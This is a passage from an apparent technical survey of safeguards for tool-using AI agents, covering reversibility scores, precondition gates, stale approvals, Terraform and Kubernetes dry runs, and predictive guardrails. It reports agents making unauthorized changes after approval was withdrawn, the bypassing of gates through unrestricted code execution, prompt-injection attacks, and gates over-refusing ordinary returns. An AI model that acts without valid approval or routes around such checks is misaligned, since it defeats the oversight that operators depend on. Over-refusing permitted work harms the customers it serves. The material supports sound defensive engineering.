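POLAR gives a whole sequence the score of its weakest step and blocks anything below 0.80. A flight change that the agent can reverse for a small fee might have a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, which gives a score of 0.855, so POLAR allows the call. With a loss of 0.2, the score falls to 0.76 and POLAR blocks the call.

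Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They used six small or mid-sized models, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and company. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had scored highest without POLAR got worse. On the retail tasks, five of the six models got worse, one of them by 0.24.

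A plausible reason for the lower scores is that POLAR refused ordinary returns. With one model, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered items to the retailer and 103 attempts to exchange them, because its list classifies both as effects on an outside party. Customers legitimately ask for both, and someone who sends back a jacket doesn't need the return to be reversible. Kang and colleagues didn't label which blocked calls would have done harm, so nobody can calculate how many of the blocks were mistakes.

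It is also unclear whether searching for an inverse helped on the airline tasks. Kang and colleagues tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It still raised one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak model may do better when something stops it from changing bookings. POLAR also never executes the undo sequence it finds, so it could approve a call whose undo would fail, as Git's did during a merge.

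### Severity, time and numbers

The retail results come from treating irreversible actions as harmful, but deleting a scratch file that has no backup is irreversible and may not matter to anyone. Treating reversible actions as harmless is more dangerous. Switching off a hospital's patient records for ten minutes takes one command to reverse and could kill someone. Waghmare and Sufi intend their classes to leave severity out, but they place all changes to access and availability in R3, which makes the classes depend a little on severity. They concede that R3 is a mixed category. An operator needs a separate estimate of how bad the harm could be before the action is undone, and how long it would last.

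A class also doesn't show how much it costs to undo an action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines reversibility by whether an agent can undo an action within a budget *k*. An action is weakly reversible within *k* if every possible outcome has some way back that costs at most *k* when things go well. It is strongly reversible within *k* if a plan guarantees the way back and costs at most *k* even in the worst case.

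In the paper's example, a shopping agent places an order and then has to get back to having the item in its cart. Returning a shipped item costs 10, and every other step costs 1. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and adds it to the cart, which costs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, and the total is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. Since either outcome is possible, placing the order is weakly reversible within a budget of 12. It isn't strongly reversible within any budget, because the item might become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, with no limit on the number of failed attempts. Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible within a budget of 1.

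The same example shows that an action can become harder to undo over time. The cost of undoing the order rises from 3 to 12 when the parcel ships, even though the agent has done nothing more. Some forms of recovery that *When Agents Act Unwatched* lists, such as cancellation windows, have a fixed deadline. Others degrade less visibly. An operator may delete backups after 30 days, and restoring a saved copy of a shared file destroys more work with every edit that colleagues make. A rating is therefore more useful with an expiry, such as "R2 until the order ships", which can then be compared with how soon anyone would notice a mistake. If an agent works overnight and its owner reads the log at nine in the morning, the owner can't use a cancellation window that closes at midnight.

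A more capable model can't make an irreversible action reversible. Zhai and colleagues point out that no planner can unsend a delivered email. They say the way to reduce the harm from such actions is to change the tools or the order of the work, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

Ratings for single calls can also be misleading when there are many calls. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company that could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. No agent could place an order above $50,000, and on average the company could recover 75 percent of an order's value. A typical $15,000 order therefore put $3,750 at risk, and 67 such orders would exceed the company's limit. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every purchase passed its own check, but the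 total unrecoverable amount exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents it was 48 times the limit, mostly because there were twenty times as many agents and the limit stayed the same.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose that all the agents share a running total of the loss that would probably remain after recovery. The software refuses any purchase that would push the total over a limit. When the recovery estimates were right, all 300 runs stayed within the limit. In another test, the alert that triggered the buying also cut the recoverable share from 75 percent to 25 percent, and losses exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs while the running total was still below it. A real supplier might similarly accept one canceled order but refuse fifty in a morning.

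## Blocking an action before it runs

A precondition check runs before an action changes anything, so it protects equally well against reversible and irreversible effects. It can only use evidence that exists at that moment, in the request or in the current state. Within that limit, how well it works depends on how the rule is written, where the harness applies it and how long its result stays valid.

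### Writing a rule

A rule has a trigger, which picks out the actions it applies to, a predicate, which is a yes-or-no test, and an outcome for the cases where the test comes out true. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and gets money regularly, but the agent may one day meet another Bob, such as a new colleague. The rule has three parts:

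- **Trigger:** the agent proposes a transfer.
- **Predicate:** the recipient is not a verified family member.
- **Outcome:** the harness pauses and asks the user to confirm.

A transfer to the son runs without user approval because the rule's predicate is false. A transfer to the colleague waits for the user's approval, and the agent stops if the user declines. AgentSpec rules can also stop the agent without user input, run a fixed action instead, or make the model re-evaluate the action.

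The predicate has to look up the account number from the proposed call in a list of verified relatives, because testing for the name "Bob" would be useless here. The agent must not be able to edit that list.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness of this kind, writes the whole decision as a function of the tool *t*, its arguments *a*, the current state *σ* and the policy *P*:

D(*t*, *a*, *σ*, *P*) ∈ {allow, ask, deny}.

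A fuller policy for transfers might look like this, with the harness using the first row that applies:

| Order | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recipient's account is on the fraud list | Deny |
| 2 | This transfer would push today's total above $1,000 | Ask |
| 3 | The recipient is not a verified family member | Ask |
| 4 | None of the above | Allow |

If a rule allowing all transfers to family were checked first, money would still go to the son's account after a thief had taken it over and the bank had put it on a blocklist. Agentao's policy therefore starts with fixed safety checks and restrictions for that run, so that a broad permission can't override a narrow prohibition.

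The state that a policy checks can include what the agent has already read. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example request "Pay my Acme invoice". The policy for this request lets the agent pay only Acme, only after reading the invoice list, and only an amount on that list. A made-up amount fails the check even though nobody knew the right amount when the task began. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent has read anything an attacker might have planted. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

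Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks, against 83 to 87 percent for a plain list of permitted tools. On a benchmark of longer tasks, the policies ruled out 65 percent with one model, and the list 32 percent. Attacks in that benchmark mostly misuse tools that the task needs anyway, and a list that allows payments to Acme also allows payments to the attacker.

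### Why the check belongs at the tool call

A developer could put the same rule in the agent's instructions instead. Another option is to divide the task into phases and offer the dangerous tools only in the phase where the agent may use them. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, compared these approaches on 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks. The rule was that the agent must verify the customer's identity before it changes anything. With the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and with the bank's relevant documents already in the prompt, they got these results:

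| Arrangement | Tasks with a change before verification | Task success | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| Planned phases | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.016 |
| Gate on write calls | 0% | 0.490 | $0.022 |

In the phased version, a program moved the agent from greeting through verification to execution, and sent it back if it reached execution without verifying the customer. But the program had to infer the conversation's phase, and when it was wrong, the agent could change an account without verifying the customer. The gate on write calls intercepted any write that came before a successful verification, whatever the phase, and returned a request to verify. None of the agent's 467 write calls ran before verification.

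The difference between 0.490 and 0.462 is within the noise, so the gate did no measurable harm to task success, but this doesn't show that it helped. The results probably understate how well phases can work, because this version also restricted the tools the model could use at each step. The gate more than doubled the model cost, to about two cents a task, because some conversations got longer.

Written instructions reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Without extra guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 made changes before verification in 41.7 percent of tasks. Files describing the correct procedure cut this to 15.6 percent, but task success also fell, from 0.250 to 0.156. Instructions affect how often the model proposes a forbidden write, and a gate determines whether that write runs.

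Most harnesses already have a place for such a gate. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists blocking hooks in Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI, among others. The tool doesn't run until the hook returns a decision, so if an injected instruction causes the model to request a call, that call must still pass the check. Some agents write a program that calls several tools, and their plan may not show which ones. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the finished code for sensitive tools and pauses for approval if it finds one.

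A gate covers only the calls that pass through it. If an agent has the database password and can run arbitrary Python, it can bypass a rule on the database tool. Tiffany and colleagues removed a general Python tool from their longer tasks for this reason, and required any policy that allowed terminal commands to specify which ones.

### Violations that raise no error

Many tools accept any well-formed request, even one that the organization's own policy forbids. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this on simulated airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More*. The airline's cancellation tool will cancel a booking even when the fare rules forbid it, and it reports success. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, old model, 78 percent of failed runs left the database in the wrong state without an error from any tool.

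Their remedy was four short functions. Each reads the tool's name, its arguments and the database, then allows or rejects the call. The function for cancellations checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The functions don't call a model or write any data. When a function rejects a call, the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

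Task success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 runs and new random seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. A wrong cancellation ruined the task, so preventing it left the agent a chance to finish properly. Some of the gain may come from the explanation given with each rejection, which Reddy and colleagues didn't test separately. The stronger GPT-5.2 also attempted forbidden changes, and its success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though nobody has repeated that run.

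In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The agents with gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. The gate looked up the booking instead of relying on what the customer said.

The gates didn't help on retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden changes. The success rate fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, but the difference could be chance, and a bug in one gate explains much of it. It helps to check whether the tool already enforces a rule before writing a gate for it. If it doesn't, an operator who owns the tool could add the rule there, where it would also apply to people and other programs.

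*NOMOS* (2026) describes using a language model once per policy version to turn the written policy into code, after which the gates run without any model. A rival design had a model review each proposed change, which took 347 model calls on the same benchmark, and task success did not differ significantly. When a smaller local model reviewed the changes, it did much worse than the gates.

### Requests that a check can test

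The rules so far test whether an action is permitted. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) instead tests whether an action, as written, can do what it is supposed to do.

He built a set of 9,930 shell commands, of which a fifth were valid. The rest named a program that doesn't exist, had broken syntax, or used an invented option. His verifier checks the syntax with the shell's own parser, looks for the program on the computer, and compares the options with the program's help text. It caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones, typically in under three milliseconds.

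The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and flagged no valid ones. Every false alarm came from the options check, when the verifier failed to find a real option in the help text. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command that fails the syntax or program check, but only warning when an option looks unfamiliar. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option cut false alarms to 7.0 percent. The test contained no errors involving that kind of option, so it couldn't show whether ignoring it would let errors through.

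These figures probably overstate the benefit. The shell would have rejected a command whose program doesn't exist anyway, so catching it early often saves only a step. Early detection matters more inside a script, where earlier lines may already have run when a later one fails. Althoubi also created the errors artificially, and the 42 commands he collected from a real model were all valid.

His results on file edits are more worrying, because those errors produce no warning. An agent can specify an edit as "replace lines 40 to 52". If a colleague has since added a line near the top of the file, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In tests on real Python files, a one-line shift caused edits by line number to corrupt 99.1 percent of the files. Edits that named a function to replace changed the wrong one 12.7 percent of the time even when the file hadn't changed, since two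 functions can share a name. Edits that quoted the old text and required an exact, unique match never changed the wrong place. If the text had changed, they failed and the agent could read the file again.

Whether a check can catch an error before an action runs depends partly on how the request is written. If a request to edit a file quotes the text to be changed, a check can compare the quotation with the file, which it can't do with only a line number. Similarly, "Pay the latest invoice" is valid whichever invoice is latest, but a check can compare "pay invoice 4711, from Acme, for $4,200" with the record and refuse it if any detail is wrong. An operator can often make this comparison possible by adding a required field for the value that the agent expects to find.

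A check can't use any of this to determine whether the action is wise. For example, a command to delete the wrong folder can have valid syntax and name a folder that exists.

### What a rule on the command misses

A sound rule can still miss what the database does. In their experiment with database triggers, Zhang and colleagues wrote the rule in AgentSpec and ran it with AgentSpec's own software. The rule stopped all nine visible unapproved writes but none of the 27 faults that triggers caused. All 27 became permanent, as they did with no rule.

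A stricter rule wouldn't have helped, and neither would a cleverer judge with the same information, as the 38 matched pairs showed. A log entry of "passed the write rule" shows that the agent asked for permitted changes, but not that the database made only those changes.

### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can also go stale, as when somebody blocklists a vendor after a manager has approved paying its invoice. One morning's events might run like this:

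- **10:00** The agent proposes paying $4,200. The vendor is not on the blocklist, so the harness sends the request to a manager.
- **10:30** The manager approves it.
- **10:50** The fraud team puts the vendor on the blocklist.
- **11:00** The harness makes the payment.

If the harness stored only "approved: yes", it pays a vendor that the company has just decided not to pay. The rule's result and the manager's approval were both correct, but they were based on the situation before 11:00.

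Zhang and colleagues built a remedy that ties each approval to one execution and to the state at the time of approval. For this payment, the record would contain the invoice, the amount, the vendor's account, the vendor's status at 10:30, an expiry time and a unique number. At 11:00 the harness compares the record with the current state and blocks the payment because the vendor's status has changed.

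If nothing has changed, the harness marks the approval as used before it sends the payment. If the bank's reply gets lost and the agent tries again, the harness sees that the approval has been used and doesn't pay twice. If the harness crashes just after marking the approval, the invoice may go unpaid until somebody investigates, which is usually better than paying it twice. When Zhang and colleagues removed the one-use rule from their system, all 20 repeated requests produced a duplicate effect, compared with none when the rule was in place.

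Choosing which facts to tie an approval to takes some judgment. Tying this one to the whole blocklist would cancel it whenever the fraud team added an unrelated company, but tying it only to the invoice would leave it valid despite the block.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on changed. For example, a user approved running a script, somebody rewrote the script, and the approval still worked. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what ran, for instance because the screen left out some of a command's arguments. Rechecking the state doesn't fix this second problem, because the approval has to identify the exact action, including any parts the screen doesn't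 show.

The two kinds of failure can also combine. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, a support ticket has two approvals. One is still live but was for an older version of the ticket, and the other was for the current version but has been withdrawn. A harness that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find both, even though neither approval authorizes the change. The harness has to check that a single approval meets all the conditions.

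Relying on an agent to notice that its approval no longer holds doesn't work well. Santos-Grueiro told five models that they could make changes only while an approval held, then, partway through the task, withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. With a notice, the counts were 1 and 0. In many of the runs without a notice, the models had no way to find out that the approval no longer held.

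Checking again just before the action leaves less time for the state to change, but it can still change between that check and the write. The receiving system can prevent this by checking and writing in one indivisible step. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose approved edit overwrote a newer version of the file. When the researchers tied approval to the file's version and checked that version as the edit ran, the system blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites in their test.

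Blocking an action is harder when one system holds the approval and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro proposes a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact action. The receiving system checks the permit and uses it up as part of the write. If someone withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the permit still works until it expires, so it should expire soon. An outside bank may not accept such permits, which leaves some gap between checking the approval and making the change.

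### When to prefer a wrong refusal

Gates can also stop legitimate work. In AgentSpec's tests with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but their gate for baggage changes was wrong in 40 of the 42 calls it blocked. Sapien's policies sometimes blocked an action because a user had written "London Luxury Hotel" and the database had "London Luxury". A similar mismatch between a rule and the work caused POLAR's refusals of ordinary returns.

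Althoubi argues that these errors are acceptable because a refusal costs a step, whereas a silent error damages the state. This is a good argument when the damage is permanent, and a simple calculation shows how much that matters. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *C* the cost of refusing it wrongly. Refusing is better on average when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

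*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a wrong refusal costs $5 of somebody's time. If a bad edit would cost $20 to repair, refusing makes sense only when the edit is more than 20 percent likely to be bad. If a bad payment would lose $50,000 for good, refusing makes sense when the probability is above about 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows the probability *p* that precisely, but the two thresholds are so far apart that a rough guess is often enough. A rule as bad as the baggage gate would be intolerable for edits but might be defensible for wire transfers, though fixing it would be better.

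The calculation assumes that every refusal is easy to reverse, but some aren't. If an agent has until midnight to cancel a subscription, a gate that wrongly blocks the cancellation at 11:58 also causes a permanent loss.

The same reasoning applies when a gate fails to return a result. Reddy and colleagues let the call through if a gate crashed, to avoid adding false refusals. Letting the call through is sensible for an edit with a backup, but a payment should wait if the fraud list is unavailable.

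The harm from a refusal also depends on what the agent does next. On one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that combines code with a model's judgment and lets the agent resubmit a flagged call once if it believes the call is correct. If the gate flags the call again, it returns an instruction to reply to the user instead. This seems reasonable where the gate might have misinterpreted the conversation, but resubmitting shouldn't override the fraud list. Offering a permitted alternative helps more. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the instructions named a staging site as the fallback if an agent couldn't publish to the live one. Approval was withdrawn without notice in 12 runs across three models, and the agents published to staging in 11 of those runs.

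A request can also pass every rule and still warrant review. If a user asks for a large wire transfer and the agent proposes exactly that transfer, there are no grounds for Sapien to block it. Tiffany and colleagues leave a separate policy to determine whether a person should confirm the transfer, since that depends on whether it can be reversed and how much risk the user accepts.

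## Rehearsing an action with dry runs, copies and predictions

A precondition check can use only evidence that already exists. A rehearsal is meant to produce new evidence about what an action would do before the agent executes it on the real system. This evidence can come from a dry run, in which the real system computes a plan without carrying it out, from a copy on which the harness runs the real action, or from a model that predicts the outcome.

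Changing invoice 4711 to "paid" set off a trigger that inserted an unapproved notification. Whether a rehearsal would reveal the notification depends on its method. A plan from the payment software would list the change to the invoice, but it would list the notification only if the developers had included trigger effects in plans. A full copy of the database has the same trigger, so running the command there would insert the notification, and a check could find it. A model that receives only the command and the invoice has no information about the trigger, though it might predict a notification because payments often lead to one.

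### Asking the real system for a plan

Terraform, a program made by the company HashiCorp, creates and changes servers, networks and other cloud resources to match a written description called a configuration. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how its dry run works:

1. Terraform reads the current state of the resources that already exist.
2. It compares the configuration with that state and notes the differences.
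3. It proposes changes that should make the resources match the configuration.

The plan command makes none of these changes. With one option set, it also returns a code that shows whether the plan contains changes, so a harness can send every plan that does to a reviewer.

A plan covers only the resources that Terraform manages. *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) gives the example of an administrator who uses another tool to add a subnet (a section of a network) to a network that Terraform created. The next Terraform plan doesn't include the subnet, even though Terraform might be about to change the network it depends on.

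Parts of a Terraform plan are forecasts, because some values don't exist until the changes begin. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a case where the plan listed two resources to change but Terraform changed only one, because data it had to reread partway through turned out to be the same as before. That error was harmless. A more serious limit is that a plan lists changes to settings but not their consequences. If resizing a server means stopping it first, the plan shows the old and new sizes but not the errors customers get while the server is stopped.

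Whoever runs the command can also choose options that make the plan less reliable. One option skips the first step, and HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. Another limits the plan to selected resources. Having the harness run the command itself, with fixed options, is therefore safer than accepting a plan from the agent. The harness should also protect the saved plan file, which contains any passwords or keys in the configuration as plain text.

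Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of computers, puts a dry run through most of the steps of a real request. The server checks that the sender has permission, fills in default values, and runs its admission controllers, which are programs that check or alter requests. It then returns the final object without storing it. Kubernetes guarantees that a dry run has no side effects, and the server rejects the dry run if an admission controller would cause one.

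This kind of dry run can reveal some hidden effects because the real admission controllers run. If a controller adds a setting to every new program, the setting appears in the returned object. Its value may differ in the real run, as may generated names and network addresses. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server processes a dry run only if every controller is declared to have no side effects in dry-run mode. For add-on controllers, the declaration is a line in a configuration file, and if somebody gets that line wrong, a dry run could have real side effects.

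A Kubernetes dry run stops at the point where the server would store an object, and most of the work starts after that. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, from the documentation of an add-on for running web services, states that no programs start, the software that would act on the stored object does nothing, and nothing contacts outside systems. A program that crashes as soon as it starts can therefore pass the dry run.

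A sequence of steps is also hard to rehearse, because a dry run doesn't save the changes that later steps depend on. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), a dry-run update of an object that doesn't exist returns a "not found" error. If an agent rehearses creating an object and then updating it, the update fails even though it would work in a real run.

Anyone reviewing a Kubernetes agent should check what "dry run" means in its logs. The command-line tool has a client-side dry run that only prints the object it would send, so the server never checks it. Requests sent directly to the server need the parameter "dryRun=All". If "dryRun" has no value, the server executes the request for real. A dry run requires the same permissions as the real request, so an agent that can send its own dry runs can also make real changes. The harness can prevent the agent from doing so by keeping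 the credentials and adding the parameter itself.

### When a correct plan becomes the wrong one

A plan describes what would happen if the action ran now. The 2021 Terraform article includes a test of what happens when it runs later. The tester planned to move a server from the size t2.micro to the larger t2.medium, saved the plan, and then changed the server by hand to t2.small. Terraform applied the saved plan anyway, and the server became a t2.medium. The tester was relieved, but the same behavior would do damage in a slightly different case:

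- **10:00** A shop's website is slow. An agent plans to move its server from t2.micro to t2.medium and saves the plan.
- **10:10** A reviewer approves the plan, because the website needs a bigger server.
- **10:20** Traffic surges, and an engineer moves the server by hand to t2.large, which is bigger still.
- **10:40** The harness applies the saved plan, and the server shrinks to t2.medium during the surge.

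The plan was an upgrade at 10:00 and a downgrade at 10:40, although nobody had edited it. The reviewer made no mistake either.

Terraform's check for stale plans wouldn't catch the engineer's change. As a reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains, Terraform gives each new version of its state record a higher serial number and refuses a saved plan if its number differs from the latest one. The engineer made the change by hand, not through Terraform, so the number stays the same. Terraform's hosted version automatically discards a saved plan if the recorded state changes, according to HashiCorp's *modes and options*.

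If somebody deletes the server instead of resizing it, the update should return an error. A reply in *When the API doesn't recognize the object ID during Update()*, a discussion among people who write Terraform extensions, recommends this because applying a plan should never do anything the plan didn't record.

Without a saved plan, Terraform reads the current state again, computes a new plan and asks for approval. At 10:40, that plan would have shown a move from t2.large to t2.medium, which a reviewer would probably have refused. This check requires someone to read the plan, and with an option that skips the approval question, Terraform would apply the downgrade and any other unreviewed change in the new plan. A harness can reduce both risks by computing a new plan just before the real run and applying it only if it matches the approved one, including the starting values.

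The state can still change in the short gap between the second plan and the update. Kubernetes can close this gap for updates that replace a whole object, because the request includes the version of the object that the sender last read. If the object has changed since then, the server rejects the update with a conflict error. A harness can send the version from the rehearsal, much as it can tie an approval to a file's version.

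In October 2025, an outdated plan caused a large outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. No AI agent was involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a system in which one program wrote plans for directing traffic to the DynamoDB database service, and three other programs applied them independently. Before starting, each of these three checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied.

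One of the programs passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, another applied a much newer plan. The check tested the right condition, but the slow program ran it only once, at the start, so the result was out of date by the time the program applied its old plan over the new one. The faster program then ran a clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that had just become active. This removed every network address for the service's main entry point in the region, and engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the effects on other AWS services lasted well into the next day.

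### Running the action on a copy

A harness can test an action on a copy of the relevant state instead of relying on a description of the action. It runs the exact command on the copy, compares the copy before and after, and discards it. If the changes are acceptable, the harness runs the command on the real system. Because triggers fire and scripts run on the copy, the test can expose effects that nobody thought to put in a plan.

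The result of a rehearsal on a copy applies to the real system only as far as the two are alike. If the copy has 1,000 customers and the real database has ten million, a command that takes a second in rehearsal might lock the real table for an hour. The copy may also be out of date, for example because an administrator has since added a trigger to the real database. A fresh copy reduces this problem, but copying a large database takes time, and the real one keeps changing while the rehearsal runs.

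A copy can also be too closely connected to the original. If it keeps the live password for an email service, the rehearsal sends real emails. The agent that deleted 48,000 live files was rebuilding a test environment at the time. According to the headline, the cause was mishandled Windows junctions, which are links from one folder to another. Before relying on a copy, somebody should check that it has no live credentials or links to the real data.

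Nobody can copy outside parties such as banks and vendors, so developers usually replace a bank with a small program that accepts every valid payment. Rehearsing with it can reveal a badly formed request, but can't show whether the real bank would accept the payment or the vendor would ship the goods.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a more specialized copy for computer security. The system investigates possible break-ins and recommends responses, such as cutting a computer off from the network. It first tries the response on a digital twin, a simplified model that is kept in line with the real network's current layout. The twin is supposed to show whether the response would cause a chain of failures, for instance by isolating the only server that translates website names into addresses. The system attaches the resulting report to the incident record.

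This is a good use of a copy, because the damage follows from connections the defender already has on record. But Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested the system's detection and speed, and report no test of the twin. Their breakdown of the typical 6.3-second response doesn't include a rehearsal either. They also point out that isolating a computer may only force an attacker to move to another one. The defender can't tell from a map of the network whether that will happen.

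### Asking a model to predict the outcome

When there is no dry run and no copy, the harness can ask a model what would happen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey such models, which they call text world models. They write the prediction as

*ŝ*(*t*+1) = *M*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*)),

where *s*(*t*) is the state that the agent can observe, *a*(*t*) is the action it is considering, and *ŝ*(*t*+1) is a description of the state that would follow. For an agent using a website, the description might be the next page. The model *M* can be a language model that writes the description itself, or a program that a language model has written to simulate the system.

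ToolEmu (2023) was an early use of the idea in AI safety. It used a language model to simulate an agent's tools, so researchers could look for risky behavior before deployment without building each tool or letting the agent cause real harm. Newer proposals add a prediction before each action while the agent is working.

The best argument for prediction is that it is sometimes the only way to rehearse an action. An agent can't copy a supplier's ordering system or do a dry run on a stranger's inbox. But a model can estimate how the system or the stranger would respond, and Li and colleagues include models that predict people's replies. A model can also evaluate several steps together, so it might flag that a harmless draft is about to be published and would then cause harm.

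Predictions can be very accurate in simple settings. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on records of text-based environments predicted about 99 percent of single steps correctly. But if errors were independent, the chance of predicting every step of a 50-step task correctly would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. The 99 percent figure also doesn't show whether the wrong predictions include the harmful cases.

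A prediction works out what the request, the known state and the model's training imply. Unlike a dry run or a copy, it adds no observation of the system. It can still be useful, because people and agents often miss implications. But a prediction made from the descriptions alone couldn't have distinguished the harmless runs from the harmful ones in the 38 matched pairs.

### Making predictions binding

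Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how much an agent should rely on predictions. They compared three arrangements:

- **No prediction:** the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- **Advisory prediction:** the agent can ask a model about the risks of an action and can ignore the answer.
- **Binding prediction:** a gate gets a prediction for each action that needs a check. If the predicted risk is too high, the gate blocks the action and the agent has to propose another, which the gate checks in turn.

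The environment's ordinary permissions and restrictions applied in all three. The agents worked on simulated household tasks and on digital office tasks that had rules about who could use which tools and data. In the main comparison, the same model acted as both agent and predictor.

For the digital tasks, the safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent breaks the rules on tools, data or the flow of information. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. The last column shows the percentage of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety:

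| Agent | Safety score: none / advisory / binding | Completion score: none / binding | Safe household tasks: none / binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 73.40 / 85.10 | 83.63 / 82.41 | 22.98% / 22.36% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 70.12 / 72.20 | 88.07 / 88.16 | 20.38% / 32.98% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 62.54 / 74.50 | 85.69 / 77.26 | 28.29% / 21.15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 75.12 / 78.29 | 89.81 / 85.15 | 27.50% / 26.00% |

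Binding predictions raised the safety score of all four agents on the digital tasks, but only Gemini clearly benefited on the household tasks. The share of GPT-5.6-Terra's household actions that failed rose from 6.08 to 12.66 percent. An action failed when the simulated home couldn't carry it out, for example switching off something that has no switch, so the figure doesn't measure harm.

The gate increased average token use (tokens are the pieces of text that models process) on the digital tasks from about 135,000 to 850,000 per task, or 6.3 times as many. On the household tasks, use rose to 3.15 times the original amount. An operator might accept such an increase for a wire transfer, but it would be hard to justify for edits to a file with a backup.

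Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B with its own predictions and with those of two other models, recording a separate baseline without predictions each time. The three baseline safety scores were 76.81, 77.40 and 78.79, so a change of a point or two may be noise. Advice lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 to 5.9 points in all three comparisons, which is harder to attribute to chance. Binding predictions raised it by 8.3 points when Qwen made them and by 2.7 and 3.7 points when the other models did.

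Advice can do harm when an agent treats a low risk score as permission. In one run, an agent about to file a compliance report noted that filing was irreversible and asked for a prediction. The predictor forecast no violations, so the agent filed the report. The evaluator then recorded a breach of a rule about access to another case.

A gate can also allow an action it blocked earlier, even though the action is no safer. In a household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip couldn't be switched off, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the gate allowed it.

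### How far ahead the predictions hold

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, by giving seven models part of a recorded run and asking whether a particular action would be risky. The action could be the current one or a later one, up to five actions ahead for digital tasks and two for household tasks.

The most useful measure here is recall, the share of risky actions that the model flags. Accuracy can mislead when most actions are safe. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95 percent accurate but has a recall of zero.

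Several models had much lower recall for later actions than for the current one, even when their accuracy held up. Qwen3.5-27B's recall on digital tasks was lower at every later step, whether or not it received the full rules for the task. Recall didn't fall steadily with each step, and the decline varied by model. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had comparatively stable recall when it judged a later action without first predicting the steps in between.

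The test itself may cause part of the decline. To judge the risk of the fourth action, a model has to predict the second and third. If it correctly predicts that one course would be dangerous but the recorded agent took another, the test counts the warning as a mistake. The decline is still a problem for anyone who wants early warnings, because a harness can't be certain of the agent's next steps either.

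### Corrupted forecasts and tested ones

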